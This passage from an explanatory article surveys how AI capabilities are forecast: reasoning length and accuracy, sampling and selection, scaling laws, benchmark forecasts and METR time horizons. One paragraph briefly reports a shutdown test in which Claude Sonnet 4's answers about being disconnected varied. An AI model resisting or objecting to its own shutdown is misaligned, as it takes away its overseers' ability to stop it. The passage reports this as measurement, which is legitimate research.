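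A model that is stuck writes more, so length can be a symptom of difficulty, just as sicker patients tend to stay longer in hospital. Cutting a model off early therefore won't necessarily improve it. To separate the effects of length and difficulty, a researcher has to compare questions of similar difficulty.

Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, did this for eight models on AIME problems and a set of graduate-level science questions. They divided the questions into easy and hard, and each model's answers into short and long. Five of their six reasoning models gave these accuracies:

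| Model | Easy, short | Easy, long | Hard, short | Hard, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 95% | 72% | 61% | 48% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 85% | 48% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 63% | 22% | 45% |
| R1-32B | 92% | 62% | 33% | 34% |

On easy questions, short answers did better in every model. On hard ones, length did not help R1 and QwQ-32B, which the researchers call "short-horizon" models, but it did help the last three, which they call "long-horizon" models. They suspect that the training method is the cause, because GRPO is biased towards long wrong answers.

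The evidence that models fall into two kinds is weak. Only Qwen3-32B shows a large benefit from length. R1-32B is classed as long-horizon because of a difference of one percentage point, although it learned by imitating R1, which is in the other group. But the table does show that a rule tested only on easy questions, such as "prefer the shortest answer", could halve Qwen3-32B's accuracy on hard ones.

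### Longer reasoning and random errors

Answers are also less consistent when a model reasons for longer. As the first section described, Hägele and colleagues found that a larger share of the model's error was random in those cases. They found the same pattern in software tasks, where models' failures were less consistent when they took more actions on a given task. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it answered differently almost every time. The fall from 60% to 47% in the shutdown test is therefore better read as a change in how often the model gives each answer than as a change in a fixed attitude.

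To see how such randomness might build up, they trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. The random share of the error rose as the path got longer. Larger models were more accurate, but their consistent error fell faster with size than their random error did. The researchers suggest that these models learn the right goal sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps.

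Averaging several answers reduces randomness much more than a larger reasoning budget does. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in a science test and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If a model's error of 0.4 is half bias and half variance, averaging 32 answers will leave the bias at 0.2 and cut the variance from 0.2 to about 0.006. The averaged answer is far more predictable than a single one, and nearly all its remaining error will recur if the question is asked again. Averaging is of little use when an agent takes actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

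### A hundred attempts and one answer

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of including a correct one, but the user still has to identify it. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra computation works best when it produces varied attempts and there is a reliable way to judge them. Otherwise it may only repeat the same mistakes.

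Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much coverage is lost in choosing a final answer in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*. They collected 80 answers from each of 20 model configurations to each of 120 competition problems. The model with the best single answers, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, was right 75.6% of the time. At least one of its 80 answers was right on 110 of the problems (91.7%). Choosing the most common answer gave the right result on only 94 (78.3%), an improvement of less than three percentage points over single answers for 80 times the computation.

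Another selection rule, choosing the answer whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, reduced accuracy from 75.6% with one answer to 65.8% with 80. A larger set of answers is more likely to include a wrong one to which the model assigns a very high probability.

On 186 newer competition problems, a language model scored each answer without seeing the solution, and the answer with the highest score was submitted. gpt-oss-20b has low, medium and high settings for how long it reasons.

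| Model | At least one of 80 answers right | Submitted answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 94.6% | 86.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low | 72.6% | 58.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium | 91.9% | 75.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high | 93.5% | 81.7% |

The last three rows fit the argument about serial computation. With 80 attempts each, the low setting solved far fewer problems than the medium one, which suggests that many short attempts did not make up for the lack of longer reasoning. However, the comparison does not hold total computation equal, since the longer settings used more tokens.

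Even a small error rate in the checker can make a search for rare correct answers unreliable. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are right, and a checker accepts all the right answers and 1% of the wrong ones. Only about half of the accepted answers will be right, and generating more answers will not change that proportion. Repeated attempts work so well in formal mathematics because a proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof by computer and accepts almost no false proofs.

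Hariri and colleagues also gave gpt-oss-20b, at the high setting, 3,600 multiple-choice questions from SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge. It averaged 45%, answering 341 questions correctly in all 80 attempts and 650 incorrectly in all 80. Random guessing among ten options would almost certainly produce the right answer at least once in 80 tries, so those 650 failures are mostly consistent errors, and further attempts would be unlikely to fix many of them.

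### Why coverage follows a power law

Forecasters would like to know how coverage will grow beyond the number of attempts they can afford. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found that it often grows smoothly over several orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, one model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The curves roughly followed

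−ln(coverage) = a · N^(−b)

where N is the number of attempts and a and b are constants. When coverage is high, the left-hand side is close to the share of problems still unsolved, so that share falls as a power of N.

As the first section described, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues traced this pattern to the few problems that a model hardly ever solves. The exponent depends on how common such problems are. Suppose the share of problems with a success rate below x is roughly c · x^b when x is small. After N attempts, the problems that remain unsolved are mostly those with success rates below about 1/N. Their share is roughly

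c · (1/N)^b = c · N^(−b)

which is a power law. The exponent b measures how crowded the benchmark is with nearly impossible problems. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1 and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(N + 1), so ten times as many attempts leave about a tenth as many problems. If b is 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the number left. A model that has failed on 20% of the problems after 100 attempts would still be failing on 10% after 1,000 and on 5% after 10,000.

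The power law holds only as long as additional attempts keep solving problems with lower success rates. If no problem has a success rate below 0.1%, the unsolved share starts to fall exponentially after a few thousand attempts, faster than the power law predicts. If the model can never solve 5% of the problems, coverage levels off at 95%. A forecaster who has made 100 attempts at each problem can't easily tell these cases apart, because a problem with a success rate of one in 10,000 will almost certainly show no successes, just like an impossible one.

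Schaeffer and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the spread of success rates directly instead of extending the coverage curve. In their tests, this method estimated b just as accurately with roughly a hundredth to a ten-thousandth of the computation. The method still requires an assumption about the shape of the spread near zero, where there is the least data.

### Search, and a proof on the third day

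Search can do far better than independent attempts if a checker can assess unfinished work. In the earlier example, a solution needs five correct choices in a row, each with a 10% chance, so complete attempts would succeed about once in 100,000 tries. If a checker could confirm each choice before the model moved on, the model would need about ten tries per choice, or 50 in all.

A poor judge can instead discard the solution. If it wrongly discards the right line of reasoning 10% of the time at each of the five stages, that line survives only 59% of the time, and later work on the other lines can't recover it. Agarwal and colleagues tested beam search, which keeps the few partial answers to which the model assigns the highest probability and drops the rest. Keeping more partial answers took more computation and either didn't improve accuracy or lowered it, which suggests that the most probable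 text is a poor guide to the best reasoning.

An AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, posed in 2009, in a long run that its developer announced in November 2026. The conjecture is about polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose values stay between 0 and 1. It is that if the value varies appreciably, at least one variable has a substantial influence on it, however many variables there are. This implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

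In *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) describes the run, which used a research system it had built around an unreleased Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it. The system later improved the result twice. In August 2026, four Stanford researchers had settled a special case of the conjecture's prediction about quantum computers. They went through the new proof and called the way it combined several lines of work "rather magical".

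An evaluator who had stopped this run after an hour or a day would have seen no finished proof. The system may not always need three days, but PSI reports no shorter runs for comparison, and one success is weak evidence of how long a system needs. If the system had the same chance of finishing in every hour, one success after about two and a half days would give a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 77% for the success rate of one-day runs. That assumption is crude, since a proof builds on earlier steps.

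Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, also does not know how much the model contributed and how much the research system did. A month before the announcement, OpenAI had released 372 mathematical results. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, called the day of that release one of the biggest in the history of mathematics. He was surprised that the conjecture was not among the results, because he assumed OpenAI had tried it. If so, a forecaster who knew the outcome of that attempt would have had reason to expect another failure. Aaronson had long believed the conjecture was true, but that belief gave no way to predict whether a particular run would prove it.

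### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely read 2025 paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, argued that longer thinking would soon stop helping. The researchers tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on small puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both failed completely beyond a certain size.

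The researchers took two further findings as evidence of a basic limit on the models' ability to reason. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, the models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi also hardly helped.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply by Alex Lawsen, attributed the models' failures to the test. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 disks, and the models had to write out every move. At five tokens a move, that is more than 160,000 tokens, well over the limit in Apple's experiment. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, but the models lost marks for not solving them. When Lawsen asked for a program to print the moves for 15 disks, models wrote it correctly. Lawsen later said that the reply had started as a joke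 and contained mistakes, but its point about the impossible puzzles was correct.

A second reply, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), reran some of the experiments and partly supported both sides. With the impossible puzzles removed, models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still had trouble at about eight disks, even when they could work in stages. Eight disks take only 255 moves, so the length limit can't explain this.

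A small, steady error rate explains much of the apparent collapse. By the p^n formula, a model that gets 99.9% of moves right will solve the puzzle 77% of the time with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a steady error rate looks like a sudden collapse when success is plotted against the number of disks. The error rate does not explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, and that finding has held up better than the claim about a basic limit.

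Later systems have shown that this length was not a fixed barrier. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 carried out 2,176 steps, about twice the number of moves in a ten-disk tower, in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that completed a 20-disk tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system gave a small model the strategy, prompted it for one move at a time and used voting to catch errors. The same kind of model would have had no realistic chance of writing out the whole solution in a single reply.

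Lewandowski and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory, arguing that failures on such puzzles can't reflect an inherent limit on what language models can compute. But they also proved that networks with random, untrained parameters can run any algorithm if the input is encoded suitably. Since untrained networks share this ability with the best models, it can't help anyone predict which of them will solve a given puzzle. The Tower of Hanoi is also a weak test of whether a model can find a method, because textbooks give the algorithm. The Aaronson-Ambainis proof is much stronger evidence on that question, since no textbook contained the argument the system needed.

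## Predicting a new model's scores from those of earlier models

A developer can fit a scaling curve to its own training runs. Outsiders rarely have a series of models that differ only in compute, and leading laboratories often don't disclose how much compute they used. Several methods instead use the thousands of published benchmark scores, or experiments on small open models, to predict how well a stronger model will do.

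### Observational scaling laws

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a method that does not require training any models. It starts with the scores of 77 open base models on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models that one developer trained in a similar way at different sizes.

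Ruan and colleagues then reduced the table to a few underlying abilities using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first combination, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. The second gave most weight to mathematics and code, and the third to programming.

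They then related these abilities to training compute C. Within a family f, an ability S rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = θ_f · log C + ν_f

The constants θ_f and ν_f differ between families because some developers get more ability from the same compute. The last step maps ability to the probability of success P on a harder task, using one S-shaped curve for all families:

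P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β·S + α)))

Here β and α are constants fitted to the models already tested on the harder task. With three abilities, each ability has its own β.

For a made-up example with a single ability, let β = 0.15 and α = −10.5.

| Ability S | Success on the harder task |
|---|---|
| 40 | 1% |
| 50 | 5% |
| 60 | 18% |
| 70 | 50% |
| 80 | 82% |

A forecaster who has tested only models at 40, 50 and 60 can predict the last two rows, because each ten points of ability multiply the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by about 4.5. The 18% at 60 therefore becomes 50% at 70. Suppose two model families both gain ten points from each tenfold increase in compute, but at 10^23 operations one is at 60 and the other at 50. At 10^24 operations, the first will succeed 50% of the time and the second 18%, a difference that a forecast from compute alone would miss. The forecast is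 also sensitive to errors in predicted ability near the middle of the curve, where a model five points better than expected will score 68% instead of 50%.

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. On tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words, the curves often predicted where scores would start rising sharply, using only models that scored slightly above chance. Predictions from training compute were much worse. Ruan and colleagues suggest that some jumps looked sudden because earlier studies plotted about five models, too few to show a steep but smooth curve. They published their formulas in May 2024, and the predictions held up when they checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

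The method also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from the scores of much weaker models, with programming ability among the most important predictors. This evidence is more limited, since GPT-4 was the only model held out on one of the two agent benchmarks.

Public score tables have many more gaps than the one Ruan and colleagues assembled. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) used a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks in which 76.7% of the entries were missing. Its method, BenchPress, estimates the missing scores from the available ones, and did better than observational scaling on that table. But BenchPress suits a new model that has comparably strong peers in the table. The paper recommends observational scaling when a forecaster has scores only for weaker models.

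### Equal pre-training, unequal models

Reasoning training makes compute a less reliable predictor of ability. By one estimate, the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero's large gain on AIME used only 3.75% as much compute as pre-training. In the made-up example, 3.75% more compute would add less than a fifth of a point of ability, so a forecaster who knew the total compute exactly would have predicted almost no change.

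The S-shaped curve relating ability to performance on the harder task might still hold after reasoning training, because a forecaster can measure the trained model's ability directly and ignore compute. But this works only if the training raises the ordinary scores and the harder one together, which it doesn't always do. When Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen and Gemma the same mathematics training, Qwen got better at planning and worse at calling tools, while Gemma did the opposite. No single measure of general ability could have predicted both results. Some of the original tests are also too easy to separate strong reasoning models from stronger ones.

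One response is to let the scaling law vary more between model families. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) does this while keeping a shared set of underlying abilities. But estimating a family's adjustment requires data on that family, so this approach offers little help in predicting the scores of the first model of a new kind.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) groups models with similar pre-training compute and estimates a level that only the best of them reach after post-training, instead of predicting a single score. If most models in a group score between 20% and 50% and the best few reach 60%, the useful forecast for a developer with good post-training is near 60%. This level can change when someone invents a better training method, as happened with reasoning models.

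A base model's scores can also help predict its scores after reinforcement learning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, base models with higher Pass@k generally had higher Pass@k after reinforcement learning too. But the gain depends on what pre-training covered, so a forecaster can't add a fixed amount to the base score. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, the gain was largest, at more than 22 percentage points of Pass@128 on very hard problems, when pre-training had included a limited number of moderately hard problems.

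### A forecast for January 2026

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) contains forecasts that anyone can now check. Its method predicts the benchmark score of the best model available at a given date, which requires a measure of ability that exists for nearly all leading models. The paper uses Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers and the results are converted into ratings. The method fits a straight line from release date to the Elo of the best models, then an S-shaped curve from Elo to the benchmark score.

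A back-test on 38 models and six benchmarks was used to choose between the methods. Each method was fitted to the earlier models by release date, then used to predict the best score among the later ones. Predicting scores directly from release date gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points, and predicting them from compute gave 11.9. Predicting Elo from release date, and then the score from Elo, cut the error to 9.5 points. Using the first principal component instead of Elo did slightly better, at 8.2, but required benchmark results that many leading models lacked. Some of the test periods covered only two months, so the back-test is weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

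The forecasts covered SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems; Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark; and RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which the starting code scores 0 and a human expert scores 1. For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, Pimpale and colleagues made one forecast for models with a simple set of tools and another for the best publicly known set-up. Epoch AI lists the best scores at the end of 2025.

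| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, simple set-up | Forecast, best set-up | Best score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

The forecast for the best set-up was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The RE-Bench result comes from only five of the seven tasks, but it is far above the forecast. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033, which is so wide that the actual date was likely to fall within it.

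The simple-set-up forecast for SWE-bench Verified did worse. Willison, who blogs about software and AI, reproduced a February 2026 leaderboard on which every model used the same minimal tools. The best score was 76.8%, compared with a forecast of 54%. When Pimpale and colleagues made the forecast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with their simple set-up and 62.2% with the best public one. They predicted that elaborate tools would add 33 points, but the best result with minimal tools was only about 4 points below the overall record. The gap probably shrank because reasoning models learned in training to plan, test and retry, which the elaborate set-ups had previously made models do.

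They had warned of this. Nearly all their data came from models that had improved mainly through pre-training, and they wrote that o1-style reasoning might make progress faster than forecast. Their dates for reaching 90% show how much faster it was:

- On SWE-bench Verified, they expected the best set-up to reach 90% around March 2026. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April. With simple tools they expected 90% in January 2028, but Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% with a minimal set-up on 1 September 2026.
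- On Cybench, they expected the best set-up to reach 90% in December 2026, with a 95% interval that began in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, scored 100%, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of a chart that Anthropic published.

The Cybench comparison needs a small correction because Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 challenges. If Opus 4.6 had failed the other five, its score would have been 87.5%, just below the threshold. Even so, the interval probably began too late.

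Faults in SWE-bench Verified make forecasts of its scores harder to judge. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, such as tests that reject correct solutions. Those roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, close to the 80.9% reached at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks faults limit scores less than this, citing estimates that only 5–10% of the problems are flawed.

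Scores of 97% are well above that supposed ceiling. Memorization may partly explain them, since OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. Pimpale and colleagues used a curve with a maximum of 100% and no term for faulty tests or leaked answers. A close match between forecast and score on this benchmark is therefore only weak evidence that the forecast was right about the models' programming ability.

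### Signals from models that still fail

Observational scaling needs some models that can already do a little of the harder task. If every model scores at chance, an S-shaped curve fitted to their scores could begin to rise almost anywhere. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) looked for a signal in such cases by fine-tuning small models (training them further on examples of the task). The fine-tuned models began to succeed earlier in pre-training than models that saw only a few examples in the prompt, and using more fine-tuning examples made success begin earlier still.

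They described a model's score with a line that is flat and then rises:

Score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pre-training loss, B is roughly the score from guessing, and A is the slope. E is the loss at which the model starts to improve. They then fitted a curve for how E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k · (log D)^a + c

where k, a and c are constants. Suppose small models begin to succeed at a loss of 2.3 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, 2.2 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 100. The threshold falls by 0.1 with each tenfold cut in examples, so at ten examples, about as many as fit in an ordinary prompt, it should be 2.0. A scaling curve for loss then shows how much compute a model needs to get there.

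Snell and colleagues tried this on four benchmarks, using partly trained versions of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model that scored close to chance. They checked the predictions against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions, and the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss on all four. To see how far ahead the method works, they removed the better small models from the fit until the predictions failed. The method worked up to 4.3 times ahead in compute on the MMLU exam and 3.9 times on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 1.9 times on a common-sense test and 2.3 times on a grammar test.

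The compute used in the largest training runs is growing about fourfold a year, so this gives about a year's warning at best. OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's results from models trained with a thousandth of its compute, but only for abilities the smaller models already showed.

Snell and colleagues also made a prediction they could not check. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. They estimated that a larger version would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. After reinforcement learning, Cheng and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved nearly a third of the CodeContests programming problems on the first attempt. Anyone who had used the Llama 2 estimate to guess when open models would be able to program would have waited for a far larger model than necessary.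 The Qwen3 result doesn't refute the estimate, which holds Meta's training data and methods fixed.

It is also unclear why fine-tuning moves the threshold. Snell and colleagues ask whether it speeds up a change inside the model or only brings out an existing ability. If the ability is already there, a fine-tuned small model may be as good a guide to what that model could do after reinforcement learning as to what a larger model could do without it.

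van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get a signal from failing models by making the test easier. They show the model part of a worked solution, and raise the hint level H from 0, the original test, to 1, where the model sees the whole solution apart from the final answer. In its simplest form, their law is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₁·C + β₂·H + β₃)))

where C is now the logarithm (base 10) of compute, or of the number of parameters. The full version also allows for a minimum and a maximum score. If β₁ is 1.5 and β₂ is 3, then half a solution helps as much as a tenfold increase in compute. A small model with half of each solution should therefore score like an unaided model with ten times its compute. Once the researchers have fitted the constants at many hint levels, they set H to zero and read off the forecast for a larger model.

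The hinted law was tested on Delphi, a series of base models trained with steadily increasing compute. Without hints, these models score close to zero on GSM8K until training compute reaches about 10^22 operations. A model trained with 10^23 operations scored 25.9%. The hinted law, fitted only to models trained with up to 10^20 operations, predicted this score to within 3 points, while an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. The hinted forecast, which covered a thousandfold increase in compute, used a stronger form of help, in which a second model that had been given the solution influenced the choice of each token.

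The paper also covers post-trained models, including Qwen3, which can reason at length. Across all the families and benchmarks, including AIME and the very hard questions of *Humanity's Last Exam*, hints cut the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. This is one of the more encouraging results for forecasting reasoning models, but each forecast was for a larger model in a family whose smaller models had already had similar post-training. The result therefore doesn't show that the law would have predicted the first reasoning models' scores from those of the ordinary models before them. The method also needs worked solutions, so it can't forecast success on open problems.

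### How many tasks follow a predictable curve?

The successes above involve a few benchmarks that researchers chose. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed existing data on many tasks and found that performance, after a suitable transformation, closely followed a straight line against pre-training loss in only 39% of cases. In others, abilities appeared abruptly or got worse with scale. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could also change the trend completely.

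*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) examines why downstream scores are hard to predict when pre-training loss is so predictable. Multiple-choice tests show one reason. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 30% and the most likely wrong option 25%, while a larger model gives them 35% and 40%. The larger model gives the right option a higher probability than the small model did, but it picks the wrong one. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options as well.

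According to a review in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), loss corresponds closely to ability across changes in size, architecture and other settings, as long as the pre-training data stays the same. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training text. At the same loss on a shared test text, one had begun to score above chance on MMLU while the other had not. Their method correctly predicted which version would improve above chance first.

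Reasoning training adds another difficulty, because it can transform a model's answers after its pre-training loss is fixed. That loss can still help predict scores if every model then gets the same reinforcement learning, as Shen and colleagues found with chess, but it can't distinguish two copies of one base model that have had different reinforcement learning.

These findings are compatible with the good results of Ruan and colleagues, who predicted test scores from other test scores, which already reflect differences in data and training. Lourie and colleagues examined predictions from loss. Ruan and colleagues also had data from dozens of models rather than a handful.

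Forecasters can also handle irregular curves without choosing a formula. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network on the training histories of openly available models. The network predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its loss on individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for S-shaped scaling laws. Such a predictor learns which shapes are common in past training runs, so it has no obvious advantage when developers train models in a new way.

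### Predicting success on a single problem

An average score such as R1's 79.8% on AIME doesn't show whether the model will solve a particular question, even one that people find very easy or very hard. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to predict success on individual questions by rating what each one demands.

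Zhou and colleagues' system, ADeLe, has 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding what other people believe, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a problem is and how much work it takes. A language model rates each problem from 0 to 5+ on every scale, following written descriptions and examples. Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 problems from 63 tasks this way and ran 15 models on them. They then plotted each model's success against the level of demand on each scale to get a profile of its abilities.

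In one example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a problem demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model's average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is only 1.25, so comparing averages would suggest that the model will succeed. But it will probably fail, because the problem demands 4 on the second scale, where the model has only 2.

ADeLe has a scale for volume, the amount of work a task takes, which separates long problems from hard ones. A test that gives credit only if the model gets all ten simple sums right makes the model look worse at arithmetic, even though the sums are no harder. ADeLe rates such a test higher for volume but no higher for quantitative reasoning.

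Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program, called an assessor, that uses a problem's ratings to estimate a model's chance of solving it. The assessor predicted individual results better than programs that used the problem's text, either as a numerical summary or as input to a fine-tuned language model. Its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks absent from its training data. This is good evidence that the ratings capture something general about difficulty, though the assessor could still be wrong too often for high-stakes use.

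Models trained to reason, such as o1 and the R1-Distill family, had higher levels of quantitative and logical reasoning, and also of social understanding, while knowledge depended mostly on model size. This fits the finding that longer thinking doesn't reliably improve answers to factual questions. Two models with the same pre-training can therefore have different profiles, so an evaluator has to measure each one.

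A change in the reasoning budget may also call for a new profile, since longer reasoning made Claude Opus 4 worse at simple counting.

ADeLe is least informative about the hardest problems. As *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) explains, a rating of 5+ covers every demand above the highest level the descriptions define. A very difficult exam question and a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to resolve for decades could both receive this rating, and a model's record on the first would then be little help in predicting its chances on the second.

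## Extending trends in task length and combined benchmark scores

A forecaster can estimate when models will gain an ability by plotting the best models' results against their release dates and extending the line. The measure has to remain useful while models improve many times over, and a single benchmark rarely does. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, for instance, came so close to the maximum within two years that they have almost no room to rise. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by expressing ability as a task length, and the Epoch Capabilities Index does so by combining many benchmarks into one score.

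### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR applied it to a later set of 228 tasks, mostly in software, such as writing a function or training a classifier.

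METR first has software engineers attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and records how long they take. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's human time. For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid timing, often because too few people succeeded, and it used an expert's figure instead. Each model then attempts the tasks several times under the same instructions, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve for each model:

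ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. The constant α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At p = 80% the left-hand side is ln 4, about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's estimates that GPT-5 has a 50% success rate on tasks that take humans 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% success rate on tasks that take 25 minutes. These two points determine the logistic curve p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α − β log₂ t))), where p is the probability of success and t is task length in minutes, with β at about 0.56 and α at about 4.0.

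| Human time for the task | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

With a horizon of about two hours, GPT-5 would fail one in five of the 25-minute tasks and still finish about a quarter of the full-day ones. The horizon therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 can do everything a person can do in two hours. It also doesn't measure how long the model works, because METR leaves that time out of the calculation.

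METR chose the logistic curve for convenience, and other shapes are possible, such as the constant-hazard curve discussed earlier. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both curves to results on a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. The models' rankings were much the same with either curve, and the horizons were of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats the horizons as summaries of one benchmark "rather than measurements of a mechanism", since they depend on which people and tasks the researchers used.

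A horizon measured on one kind of work can't be assumed to hold for another. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR estimated horizons for benchmarks that provided only an overall score by assuming a β of 0.6, roughly the average in its original study, and finding the horizon that would produce that score. Suppose every task on such a benchmark takes a person an hour and a model scores 80%. The estimated horizon is 5 hours if β is 0.6 and 11 hours if β is 0.4. If the model scores 50%, the estimate is one hour whatever β is. METR therefore warns of large errors when the estimated horizon is far from the typical length of a benchmark's tasks.

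### From seven months to under four

METR's first paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years, reaching just under an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer history.

METR updated the measure in November 2026 with a new task set, TH2, which includes much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warn in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites the news site The Information for a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. By the same account, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra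 can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019 to early 2025) | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 185 days (2024) | 3.9 times | 15 times |
| 135 days (2025) | 6.5 times | 42 times |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 update) | 10 times | about 100 times |

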